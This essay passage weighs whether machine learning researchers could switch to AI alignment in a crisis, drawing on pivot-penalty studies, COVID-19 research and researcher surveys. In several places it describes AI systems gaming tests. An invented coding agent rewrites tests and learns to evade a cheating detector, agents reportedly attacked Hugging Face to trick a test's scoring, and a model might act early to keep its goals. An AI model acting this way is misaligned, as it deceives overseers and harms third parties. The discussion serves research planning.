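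Newcomers are unlikely to learn this judgement from reading alone. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* holds that taste depends on both theoretical knowledge and close practical familiarity with a field. Olah, who helped to establish interpretability as a subject, suggests that people stuck searching for the perfect problem should help with somebody else's project. In a surge, experienced researchers could likewise choose the problems while newcomers run the experiments and learn from those choices. The number of experienced researchers needed would then depend on the number of teams, and would be far smaller than the number of newcomers.

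### One failure seen by two researchers

Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a coding agent trained to repair programs until they pass a set of tests might sometimes rewrite the tests instead.

Ruth, who has spent her career in mainstream machine learning, sees a faulty reward. She builds a detector for altered tests, penalises the agent whenever the detector flags a run, and retrains. The detector flagged 360 runs in 1,000 before retraining and now flags 10 in 1,000.

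Daniel, who has worked on alignment for years, asks what the agent learned from the penalty. Training punished only the cheating that the detector caught. As Yudkowsky puts it, optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes the thoughts better and partly makes them harder to detect, and the same could be true of bad behaviour. Daniel therefore has people read the code from every run, including those the detector passed, and keeps their findings out of the training. These are the invented results:

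| Per 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 400 | 90 |
| Cheating the detector caught | 360 | 10 |
| Cheating the detector missed | 40 | 80 |

Ruth's change has cut cheating by more than three-quarters, but it has also doubled the amount that nobody would notice without Daniel's audit. The detector now catches only one cheat in nine. A company that mainly wants working code should be pleased with this result, but much less so if a single undetected act could do serious damage.

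Ruth would understand Daniel's way of looking at the failure, because machine learning researchers routinely keep some data out of training to test a model fairly. She could probably run his audit well soon after hearing the idea. It might take her longer to start asking such questions herself, but this is a smaller obstacle than Yudkowsky suggests if only a few people on a team need to ask them.

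The audit works because people can read the code and recognise cheating. Christiano lists, among other difficulties, an AI system that tampers with its sensors in ways people could not recognise even after examining its plans for a very long time. Daniel has no audit for that case and Ruth has no score to improve, so both might do what Carol did and return to an easier problem.

### When experienced researchers disagree

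Alignment researchers disagree sharply about which work is worth doing. Schulman listed debate among the methods he thought mainstream researchers underrate. Wentworth used it as his example of work that produces results without getting closer to a solution. Yudkowsky wrote that he was still the only person able to produce a list like his. Christiano found some of Yudkowsky's reasoning sloppy and did not think he had special expertise in how research makes progress.

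Experienced alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, so they cannot all be right. This makes it harder to argue that insiders have a judgement newcomers lack, since experience alone evidently doesn't bring people to the same view. The disagreement weakens the insiders' claim to have good judgement more than it weakens the claim that alignment needs it. It also does little to help optimists about a pivot, because a newcomer looking for a mentor would have to choose between people who consider each other's work irrelevant.

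Christiano argues that if someone's intuitions come from years of evidence, they should predict events better than the intuitions of people who lack that evidence. He offers to test this by making predictions against Yudkowsky, and mentions two past predictions that he thinks Yudkowsky got wrong: that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. Two old predictions are a small sample, and neither was about the merits of a piece of alignment research.

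The insiders agree somewhat more about what could go wrong. Christiano says about half of the ten difficulties he lists overlap with Yudkowsky's, and both worry about AI systems that learn to please their overseers instead of doing what the overseers want. A mentor could teach newcomers to check for these failures without settling which research programme is best. Organisations could also divide newcomers among mentors from rival schools, so that one school's mistake would not misdirect all of them.

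### What would count against each side

The claim that alignment takes years of specialised judgement would look much weaker if mainstream researchers, in their first year of alignment work, regularly posed new problems that experienced researchers from rival schools of thought rated as highly as their peers' problems, without knowing who wrote them. It would also look weaker if newcomers could predict as well as veterans which safety results will hold up on the next generation of models. A good monitor built by newcomers in three months would be only weak evidence against the claim, since even someone who accepts it could expect that.

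The opposing claim, that skill in machine learning is enough, would be less plausible if newcomers' results mostly failed on later models in ways that veterans had predicted, or if newcomers with capable mentors, enough computing power and no pressure to publish still abandoned the hard problems. A large number of papers would not offset either finding. The rapid growth of interpretability and evaluation is weak evidence for either side until somebody checks whether the results lasted.

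Yudkowsky's version is harder to test because he believes hardly anyone can recognise progress, so he could reject any panel's verdict. Predictions about the next models avoid that problem, but only where people can still check what the models did.

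## What publication records show when researchers change subject

Scientists have changed subject in large numbers before, most suddenly in 2020 when COVID-19 spread. Databases of papers record which fields these scientists came from and how other researchers received their work. These records can reduce the guesswork about how much researchers lose by changing subject, but they can't show whether a newcomer to alignment would ask the right question.

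### Measuring a pivot

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far a paper moves from its author's earlier work by looking at the journals it cites. They worked out what share of its references went to each journal, and did the same for the papers the author had published in the previous three years. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, a and b:

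pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose there are only three journals. A researcher's earlier papers took half their references from the first journal and half from the second, which gives the list (0.5, 0.5, 0). Her new paper cites the second and third journals equally, which gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.25. Each list has a length of √0.5, so the two lengths multiply to 0.5. The cosine similarity is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, and the pivot is 1 minus the similarity, which is also 0.5. The pivot would have been 0 if she had kept citing the first two journals equally, and 1 if she had cited only the third.

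The real lists cover about 40,000 journals. Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the range of pivot scores. One had studied coronaviruses in camels and wrote about isolating the new virus, a pivot of 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third went from modelling urban crime to forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95.

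Hill and colleagues compared 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, counting a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. They call this decline the pivot penalty. It appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to check, and in most fields it has grown steeper over time.

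On average, papers with the smallest pivots reached the 58th percentile of citations for their field and year, and those with the largest reached the 36th. The two groups must still overlap a good deal. They overlap much less at the very top, where low-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely as high-pivot ones to pass the highest citation thresholds. The penalty should therefore matter more in a crisis that depends on a few outstanding results than in one that needs a lot of competent work.

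These comparisons leave out research that no journal accepted. Among about a million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were later published, but only two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were published within five years. If the same proportions hold for research in general, the chance of a hit from the largest pivots is closer to 1.5% than 2.2%.

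### How much of the fall comes from moving

Researchers who move far from their subject may differ from those who stay. They might be less established, for example, or leaving a subject in which they were doing badly. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each researcher's papers only with one another. In a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, papers with a pivot of 1 were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be hits than papers with a pivot of 0. Among papers by the same researcher, the gap was 4.1 points, so differences between researchers accounted for nearly half of the raw gap.

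Some of the remaining fall could come from reputation, since a virologist's reputation may not help in economics journals. To test this, the study compared papers by the same researcher in the same journal, where the editors and most of the readers are presumably the same. The penalty was 26% smaller but still 3.1 points. This comparison probably understates the role of quality, because the same editors had already accepted all of the papers.

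Hill and colleagues used retractions to get closer to an experiment. When a journal withdraws a paper, researchers who were building on it may have to change direction for reasons little related to their ability. The team took 13,455 retracted papers and followed researchers who had cited one before its retraction but had not written it. They matched them with researchers who had cited different papers from the same journal and year. Those who had cited a retracted paper at least twice later made pivots that were 0.037 larger on average, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

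This is good evidence that losing part of the basis for one's work reduces its impact, but weaker evidence about how much the pivot itself reduces it. Dividing the fall in hits by the rise in pivot size implies that going from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 19 percentage points, more than twice the largest of the ordinary estimates. Retractions probably hurt researchers in other ways too, perhaps by wasting work in progress or by putting readers off the whole topic. The problem is plainer in a smaller study of 843 researchers who had relied on psychology results that later failed to replicate. The same division there gives a fall of 112 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability, though the estimate is also very imprecise.

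Another possible explanation for the large figure is that being pushed into a new subject sets researchers back more than choosing one. A company that reassigned its researchers to alignment would be pushing them. The retraction data don't distinguish this explanation from the others.

Hill and colleagues found little sign that researchers adapt more easily early in their careers. Among researchers with similar recent output, the estimated penalty within one person's work was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine and 3.1 points after that. The margins of error are wide enough that the true penalty could be the same at all three stages.

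*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a doctorate outside their previous discipline are already at a disadvantage in admissions, before they have had time to build a reputation they could lose. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. But a recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage, a result the paper treats as suggestive. Such a recommender might vouch for good applicants whom the committee would otherwise misjudge, or might agree to recommend only applicants who already know the subject. Either way, established alignment researchers could help with a surge by identifying promising newcomers as well as by training them.

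### The rush into COVID-19 research

The pandemic is the closest precedent for researchers across much of science changing subject in a crisis. By May 2020, 4.5% of new scientific papers were about COVID-19. Hill and colleagues found that these papers had a median pivot of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers. Researchers were willing to move far from their earlier work, and many published within months.

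In more than 80% of fields, researchers who published on COVID-19 were on average further into their careers than colleagues who didn't, and their earlier work had received more citations. Their COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more co-authors than was usual in their field, and an unusual share of those co-authors were people they hadn't worked with before. They were also less likely to name a grant that had paid for the work, which suggests that researchers did much of the early work without waiting for funders.

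The pivot penalty appeared here as well, with expected impact falling by 61% from the smallest pivots to the largest. Papers from 2020 had not had time to gather many citations, so Hill and colleagues estimated their impact from the journals that accepted them. They scored each journal by the share of its papers that had become hits over the previous two decades.

The penalty persisted in large and small teams, and in teams with and without new co-authors, although larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact overall. These results don't rule out a benefit from pairing newcomers with specialists, because the measure averages pivot across each paper's authors. A specialist with a pivot of 0.2 and a newcomer with a pivot of 0.9 average 0.55, the same as two people who each moved a moderate distance, even though the two teams might work very differently.

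The COVID-19 figures are also less consistent across fields than those for science as a whole. Larger pivots went with lower impact among COVID-19 papers in only 59.5% of the 111 fields with enough papers to check, compared with 89.5% of fields for other research that year. Some fields had only a few dozen papers, so some of the exceptions may be due to chance. Still, part of the 61% probably comes from differences between fields, such as virologists publishing in better journals than economists, rather than from the effect of larger pivots on researchers within each field.

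With that caution, the 61% fall is the nearest thing to a measurement of how newcomers compare with specialists in an emergency. It would mean that the researchers who moved furthest had 39% of the expected impact of those who barely had to move. The earlier example of 3,000 newcomers assumed each would be 30% as productive as a specialist. Raising this to 39% would bring the break-even point forward only from ten months to nine. The larger uncertainty is whether a journal's past citation record indicates how useful the research is at all.

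### What citations leave out

The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of an earlier version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the study's data and breadth but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting further and measured distance by fields instead of journals. The evaluator was also concerned that the rewards for a pivot might come later than those for ordinary work, and that journals' preferences might have changed over time.

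Hill and colleagues have reasonable answers to the concerns about timing and journals. The penalty is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years. It also appears when they replace the list of journals with 154 broad fields, although few papers then count as large pivots. Changing preferences are a bigger problem for the COVID-19 result because it relies on journal placement. If editors relaxed their standards to get pandemic papers out quickly, those papers would still have received the journal's old score.

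The concern about benefits matters most in a crisis, because researchers who pivot may lose citations and still do more good by working on a much more important problem. If a researcher keeps 39% of her usual chance of a hit after moving, she should move when a hit on the emergency is worth more than about 2.6 times as much to society as a hit on her old subject. A serious crisis would easily meet this condition. The pivot penalty is therefore mostly a reason to expect less from each newcomer, and it hardly ever justifies staying away.

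Citation counts also leave out much of the work people need in an emergency. An engineer who finds the flaw that is letting AI agents escape from a test environment may write three paragraphs for colleagues and no paper. A newcomer who repeats a safety test and confirms the first result has done useful work that few people will cite. Harmful work can also be highly cited. A convenient but misleading benchmark can collect thousands of citations while companies use it to justify releasing a model they should have held back.

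The study includes some measures from outside academia. Papers with large pivots are less likely to be cited in later patents. Hill and colleagues also valued listed companies' patents by how the company's share price moved on the day it received each one, and patents with larger pivots were worth less. Company research managers often decide what inventors work on, so this is some evidence that people assigned to distant problems do work that investors value less. But investors were pricing expected profits, and much safety work has no obvious buyer.

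How long the penalty lasts is also unclear. The study measures each pivot by comparing one paper with the author's previous three years of work. A researcher who stays in the new subject has smaller pivots after the first, because her recent papers already cite its journals. The headline figures therefore describe early papers after a move better than later ones, though researchers may only have time for one paper in a crisis lasting months.

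### Machine learning's own move to language models

Many machine learning researchers have recently moved into work on language models. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) studied 16,979 preprints on language models from January 2018 to September 2023. They asked how many of the authors had ever published on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

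In 2023, 49.5% of first authors, who usually do most of the work on a paper, were new to the field, up from 41% the year before. The share also rose from 29% to 39% among last authors, who are usually the senior members of a team, so established researchers were moving as well as students. Movva and colleagues counted 2,746 new first authors in 2023, of whom 57% had at least one earlier paper in another field. Roughly 1,500 people therefore changed subject in under nine months. Many of the rest were probably new to research.

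About half of the newcomers' earlier papers were in computer vision and general machine learning. They had also published more than experienced authors on software engineering, robotics, security and social networks. Much the same people might move to alignment in a crisis. The newcomers' speed suggests that a capable researcher needs months at most to learn to use a new kind of model well enough to write a paper.

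Researchers who moved to language models mostly kept their old questions, however. Movva and colleagues found that newcomers tended to use the models in their home fields. Newcomers wrote more about combining images with text, applications of ChatGPT and uses in the natural sciences, while experienced authors wrote more about interpretability, reasoning and evaluation. If researchers did the same in a surge into AI safety, many would write about whatever aspect of it lay nearest to their old subject. For security researchers, that could be exactly right. Newcomers in 2023 did write more about privacy and attacks on models, and people who know how software gets broken into would clearly be useful against AI agents that do this.

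The comparison is imperfect. Movva and colleagues classified papers by automated methods that make some mistakes, and they covered less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They recorded what newcomers wrote about but didn't assess its quality. The incentives also differed, since researchers who moved to language models in 2023 could expect more citations, more job offers and more interesting results.

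Interviews with language researchers give a better idea of how a field's questions change during a rush. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 of them between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years, in which an important paper introduces a method and researchers then apply it to one task after another. One interviewee compared this to picking low-hanging fruit, and another to following a bandwagon. They said researchers turn in larger numbers to the method's problems, including how it works inside and where it is biased, only after the easy applications run out.

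Gururaja and colleagues call the earlier phase "exploit" and the later one "explore". Most interviewees considered exploit work low-status, though some had done it early in their careers as a hedge against riskier projects. They also saw some value in it, because trying the obvious ideas everywhere shows which ones fail, which gives later researchers something to explain.

A surge into alignment would probably begin in the same way, with newcomers running existing methods for detecting deception or filtering harmful outputs on every available model. This could be just what people need in a short crisis, because an organisation that has to choose a monitor this month benefits from knowing which ones fail on which models. But the harder questions tend to come later in the cycle, and a crisis might be over before researchers got to them. Experienced researchers could shorten the wait by giving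 newcomers a list of known weaknesses to investigate at the start.

The interviewees also remembered an earlier influx. Before the 1990s, language processing was a small field where, one of them recalled, everybody knew each other. People judged a system by watching a demonstration and discussing it. The field grew quickly after statistical methods arrived, and some interviewees thought standard benchmarks spread partly because personal contact could no longer coordinate so many people's work.

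Researchers disagreed about whether the shift to benchmarks was an improvement. Some complained that funders stopped supporting ideas that did not score well immediately, and blamed this for the long neglect of neural networks. Others said that benchmarks had brought people together and forced the field to give up elegant techniques that did not work. Alignment might go through the same shift if thousands of people joined it quickly. Benchmarks would make it harder for respected researchers to protect a favourite idea that fails, but they would also draw people towards whatever someone could measure in time, a drift Wentworth already complains about.

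Rapid growth also strains peer review. The number of authors publishing in the main language-processing venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. One senior researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that most reviewers were now junior people who had not seen the effort behind earlier papers, and another reported never being reviewed by peers. Interviewees also said that pressure to publish pushes junior researchers towards work close to current methods, because work further from those methods takes longer to start. If many researchers moved into alignment at once, many reviewers would be newcomers too, which would weaken the hope that mediocre reviewers can make up for one another's mistakes.

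Several interviewees said that researchers also choose methods partly by how easy the available software makes them to use. Anyone who prepares shared tools for a future surge would therefore be choosing many of the questions newcomers work on. For example, newcomers given a toolkit for auditing what a detector misses would audit detectors, while those given one that only reports a score on a fixed test would try to raise the score.

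### A short move by literature, perhaps a long one by question

Much alignment work cites similar literature to mainstream machine learning. Suppose 60% of a researcher's past references are to papers from general machine learning conferences, 30% to papers from language-processing conferences and 10% to journal articles. In her first paper on monitoring AI agents, 50% of the references are to papers from the general conferences, 30% to papers from the language conferences and 20% to reports by safety organisations. Her pivot would be about 0.07, less than half that of the coronavirus specialist who wrote about a new coronavirus. Based on the evidence from science as a whole, she should expect only a small penalty.

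A machine learning researcher's measured pivot might be quite different from her actual change of subject. Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, and Hill and colleagues note that databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. A researcher who always cites the latest proceedings can therefore appear to have moved a long way without changing subject. They suggest this is one reason three small computing fields, including distributed computing, show no pivot penalty, although the larger fields of computer science do. Citing preprints could have the opposite effect if the database files papers on many subjects under a single preprint series. The measured size of any one move within machine learning is therefore not very reliable.

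Even a perfect list of references would not show what question a researcher is asking. Ruth and Daniel, the invented researchers who studied the cheating coding agent, could have cited the same papers on reinforcement learning. Ruth wanted to reduce the cheating she could detect, and Daniel wanted to know what the agent had learned from the penalty. If Ruth took up Daniel's question and cited those papers again, the measured pivot between her two papers would be close to zero.

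The crime modeller, by contrast, had a pivot of 0.95, which is close to the maximum. But one of the modeller's earlier papers was about processes in which each event makes further events more likely, a natural way to think about an epidemic, and another was about how viral processes spread through networks. Although the literature was new, much of the mathematics was probably familiar. References evidently reflect what a researcher has read better than they reflect the skills or habits of thought the researcher brings to a new subject.

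*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* distinguishes papers that span several disciplines in their topic from papers that do so in the literature they draw on. Both types were modestly related to reviewers' ratings, but the direction depended on the type and on how well topic and literature matched. Reviewers for journals that describe themselves as interdisciplinary rated both types more highly. These ratings can't show whether distance in topic or in literature makes research harder to do, but they do suggest that a single number for the size of a pivot can hide important differences.

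Movva and colleagues' newcomers also fit this pattern. They adopted a new tool and read new literature but kept their old research questions. A mainstream researcher moving to alignment may instead have to change questions while keeping the same tools and much of the same literature. The rush into language models does not show how long that change takes, because most of the researchers who joined it did not need to make it.

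Engineering and monitoring work is probably close to mainstream machine learning in both its literature and what newcomers have to learn, so the low end of the pivot penalty seems a fair guide. Evaluation and interpretability also share most of their literature with mainstream machine learning, but newcomers have to learn to doubt a good score, and a measure based on citations is likely to understate how much they have to learn. Conceptual alignment may be distant in both its literature and what newcomers have to learn. Much of its literature consists of forum posts and reports that journal databases cover poorly, so publication records are least informative about the work that optimists and pessimists disagree about most.

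## Whether machine learning researchers would be willing to switch

Publication records show which researchers moved to alignment, but not how many others would. Estimating that requires asking researchers or watching what they do when they become alarmed. Their answers and actions can differ greatly, because saying in a survey that safety research deserves more attention requires no sacrifice. Signing a public letter might annoy an employer, and switching to alignment means giving up current projects, perhaps some salary, and a subject the researcher is already good at.

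### What 97 researchers said in 2022

In February and March 2022, an interviewer talked to 97 people about advanced AI and its risks. The interviewer found 92 of them through the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

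The interviewer put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down. As an example, the interviewer described an AI chief executive that needs human approval and learns to leave awkward information out of its memos.

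For each argument, 55 people said at some point that it was valid. This count is generous because some of them also said at another point that it was invalid. Those who disagreed often expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, or tests to catch faults before release. Others thought designers would not choose a goal that led to such behaviour. Seventeen people considered deliberate misuse of AI a bigger problem.

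Agreeing with the arguments did not seem to make people more interested in working on alignment. Of the 55 people who told the interviewer whether they were interested, 13 potentially were and three already did such work. Among the 50 who also gave a view on the first argument, 24% of those who accepted it were interested, compared with 31% of those who did not. The 31% is only four people, and the interviewer tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the ones who were asked despite rejecting them may have been unusually open to the idea. Still, the interviews give little reason to think persuading researchers of the risk is enough to recruit them.

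Almost all of the 13 had conditions. They would need to learn more about the problem, or would want a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. People who weren't interested mostly said alignment was not their problem, since they had other skills and priorities. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first, and some felt they were too far from the forefront of AI to be a good fit.

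Thirteen out of 55 is 24%, but the share falls to 13% if nobody else among the 97 would have been interested. The earlier invented figure of a tenth of researchers willing to pivot is therefore not obviously too low, especially since expressing interest in a conversation is much easier than switching to alignment work.

The interviewer emailed 86 of the participants in July 2022, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to take a new action in their work. The interviewer did not ask whether they had changed research area, and a "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project.

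Of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment, 11 replied, and none reported a new action. This may be luck, since it would happen about one time in six if each person had the same 15% chance as the whole group. All 12 people who did something new had either said no to alignment research or given no answer about it. In this small sample, at least, stated interest was a poor guide to what people did next.

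### Approval of safety research

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups of researchers about AI risk since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The first three surveys had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents.

The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. DailyAI gives about 70% for the 2023 survey. Support hardly changed over this period, while on one wording of the question, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. (AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that another of its four wordings already had a median of 10% in 2023.) Support was already high, so the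 small change may be weak evidence of how researchers would react to further alarm.

Researchers who want more safety research don't necessarily want more alignment research, because they can think a catastrophe is fairly likely and still worry more about deepfakes. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought AI's ability to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question.

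*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, reports that 41% of respondents called alignment a very important problem, and says it is crazy not to rank alignment among the most important problems in the field. A possible explanation, raised in the discussion, is the view that a problem only becomes important once somebody has a reasonable way to attack it. Many good scientists choose their work in roughly this way. This view would also explain why the people interviewed in 2022 wanted a specific question before they would consider switching.

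AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at one or more of six leading venues in 2023 to take its survey, and about 10% responded. The organization thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. That is a serious gap for anyone planning a surge, because these staff have the most direct access to the systems that might cause a crisis.

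These answers also predate the incidents of summer 2026. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. In the earlier AI Impacts survey, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% said faster progress would. The surveys are weak evidence of a shift in opinion because their questions differed and 103 people is a small sample.

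In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This suggests that many researchers would probably take a crisis seriously, but the interviews don't show that they would leave their current work.

### Signing a letter and changing jobs

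In 2023, many AI experts signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. All three companies went on to build much more powerful systems. The signatories may well have been sincere, but signing did not require them to change what they worked on.

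Signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, are better evidence than anonymous survey answers because signatories accept some public risk. But we still can't infer from them how many researchers would switch to alignment work, since a researcher could sign the letter and continue with the same project. To find that out, somebody would have to check what the signatories were working on a year later and compare them with similar researchers who hadn't signed.

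Even people who act on their alarm may not turn to alignment research. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, echoed the warning and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

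Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes how differently the interviewees responded to similar worries. Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

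If alarm mainly leads to resignations and campaigning, companies could have fewer people doing technical safety work just when they need them. But the alarm could also make companies more willing to fund that work. Palisade's interviews can't show which is more likely, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented in its sample.

The 2022 follow-up and these career decisions are the only evidence in this section about behaviour. The follow-up relied on self-reports, and the career decisions involve a handful of people already close to the subject. We still lack a good estimate of how many ordinary machine learning researchers would switch.

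### Pay, publication and interest

Pay is probably the easiest barrier to remove. Suppose 1,000 researchers would each lose $200,000 a year by moving from a company to a nonprofit. A funder could make up the difference for $200 million a year. If half of them would have moved anyway, the funder pays $400,000 a year for each additional researcher, which is expensive but might be acceptable in an emergency. A company that reassigns its own staff, as some did in 2026, can avoid the problem by keeping their salaries the same.

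Money seems less likely to create interest. In an online discussion, Yudkowsky said he would gladly pay the mathematician Terence Tao to work on alignment if Tao wanted to, but that his advisers always told him people at that level won't work on problems that don't interest them, whatever the pay. He added that this had been extensively checked for university professors, and that paying them did not work particularly well.

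He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this. Another participant replied that the field should test the idea on Tao and people like him, and noted that the mathematician John von Neumann sometimes took contract work for extraordinary sums. A professor with a secure job and a favourite problem also seems a poor guide to how a doctoral student would respond, since the student may care less about salary than about publishing a paper in time to get the next job.

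Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has appealed to scientists by stressing the importance of the work instead of pay. He imagined pausing the push for more capable systems as they became dangerous and bringing the world's best scientists together to study them. He said he had told the mathematician Terence Tao that this was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The plan would require people who have spent their careers following their own curiosity to agree to drop their current work.

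The rush into COVID-19 research suggests that urgency can be enough to make researchers switch fields, even without new money. Researchers who moved to language models gained both career rewards and interesting work, so we can't tell how much each motivated them. A funder could learn more by offering fellowships to a randomly chosen half of a group of qualified applicants, then checking a year or two later how many in each half were working on alignment.

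Outside researchers would also need access to the systems they want to study. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a funder could pay a university researcher well and still be unable to give her access to the system that made her want to switch.

### Whether a warning shot would change this

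A few of the obstacles from 2022 are already weaker. Some people wanted examples of dangerous behaviour in real systems, and now there are some. Others expected testing to catch problems, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from within a test. Interviewees in 2022 who expected advanced AI sooner were also more interested in alignment, and AI Impacts' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task has moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the latest one. This suggests that more than 13% of researchers might now be interested, though nobody has repeated the interviews.

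Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to make poor use of such warnings. The companion page to If Anyone Builds It compares AI developers with the NASA engineers who investigated the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. The engineers traced the fire's probable origin to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and could then redesign the spacecraft. But when an AI system misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. On this view, people learn little from an accident unless they already nearly understand the system.

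They also think people get used to warnings. People can easily dismiss an AI system's first attempt to escape as a laboratory curiosity, and a slightly more competent attempt then no longer seems new. If a disaster does cause alarm, the response may not address the actual problem. After COVID-19, governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to remove. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might argue for building more powerful AI to defend against pandemics.

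Other people who think about AI risk are more hopeful that a useful warning will come. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a misaligned model that predicts that it will lose its goals might act early and clumsily. AI abilities are also uneven, and a system that is excellent at some tasks could badly overestimate its chances at others. People might respond well or badly to such a warning, so it is worth preparing for one. Deciding in advance what to do after a given kind of incident could make people less likely to panic or be tempted to explain it away.

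The two sides disagree more about how likely a clear warning is than about preparation. *If Anyone Builds It* also urges people to prepare, and its Iraq example shows how much influence a group with a ready plan can have after a shock. That influence isn't always good, so it matters who has a plan and whether it addresses the actual problem.

In 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to trick it. This diagnosis is more specific than the comparison with Apollo would suggest. It explains the agents' goal, but not what in their training made them willing to attack a company to achieve it.

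The companion page's examples also mostly concern governments, and researchers may respond differently. Scientists moved into COVID-19 research within months, while governments did little about dangerous laboratory work. An AI incident could likewise attract many researchers even if new laws stalled.

Preparation could address some of the reasons researchers gave for hesitating to switch. Alignment researchers could write short introductions for people in computer vision, language processing or security, with specific questions suited to their skills. Universities and companies could agree in advance to let staff move for six months and then return, which would make trying alignment less of a career risk. Researchers could also state now what kind of incident would persuade them to switch, so colleagues could ask them about it if such an incident happened.

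## How much safety research grew after 2022 and who joined

Many people took up safety research after 2022 without a disaster to prompt them. The field has no official register, so researchers have estimated its growth by counting staff or papers. The two methods produce very different estimates, largely because they cover different people.

### Counting staff

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, at 67 active organisations. He had estimated about 300 in 2022. For the 2025 figure, he listed the organisations he could find and guessed the size of each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. His estimate for policy, governance and advocacy rose faster, from about 100 to 500.

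A field that doubles in three years grows by 2^(1/3) − 1, or about 26% a year. McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to his data for 2010 to 2025 and got 21%. The fitted rate is lower partly because he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety FTEs in 2010. This makes the early field look too large and its later growth too slow. One reader who remembered 2015 guessed that the field had at most 30 people that year, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

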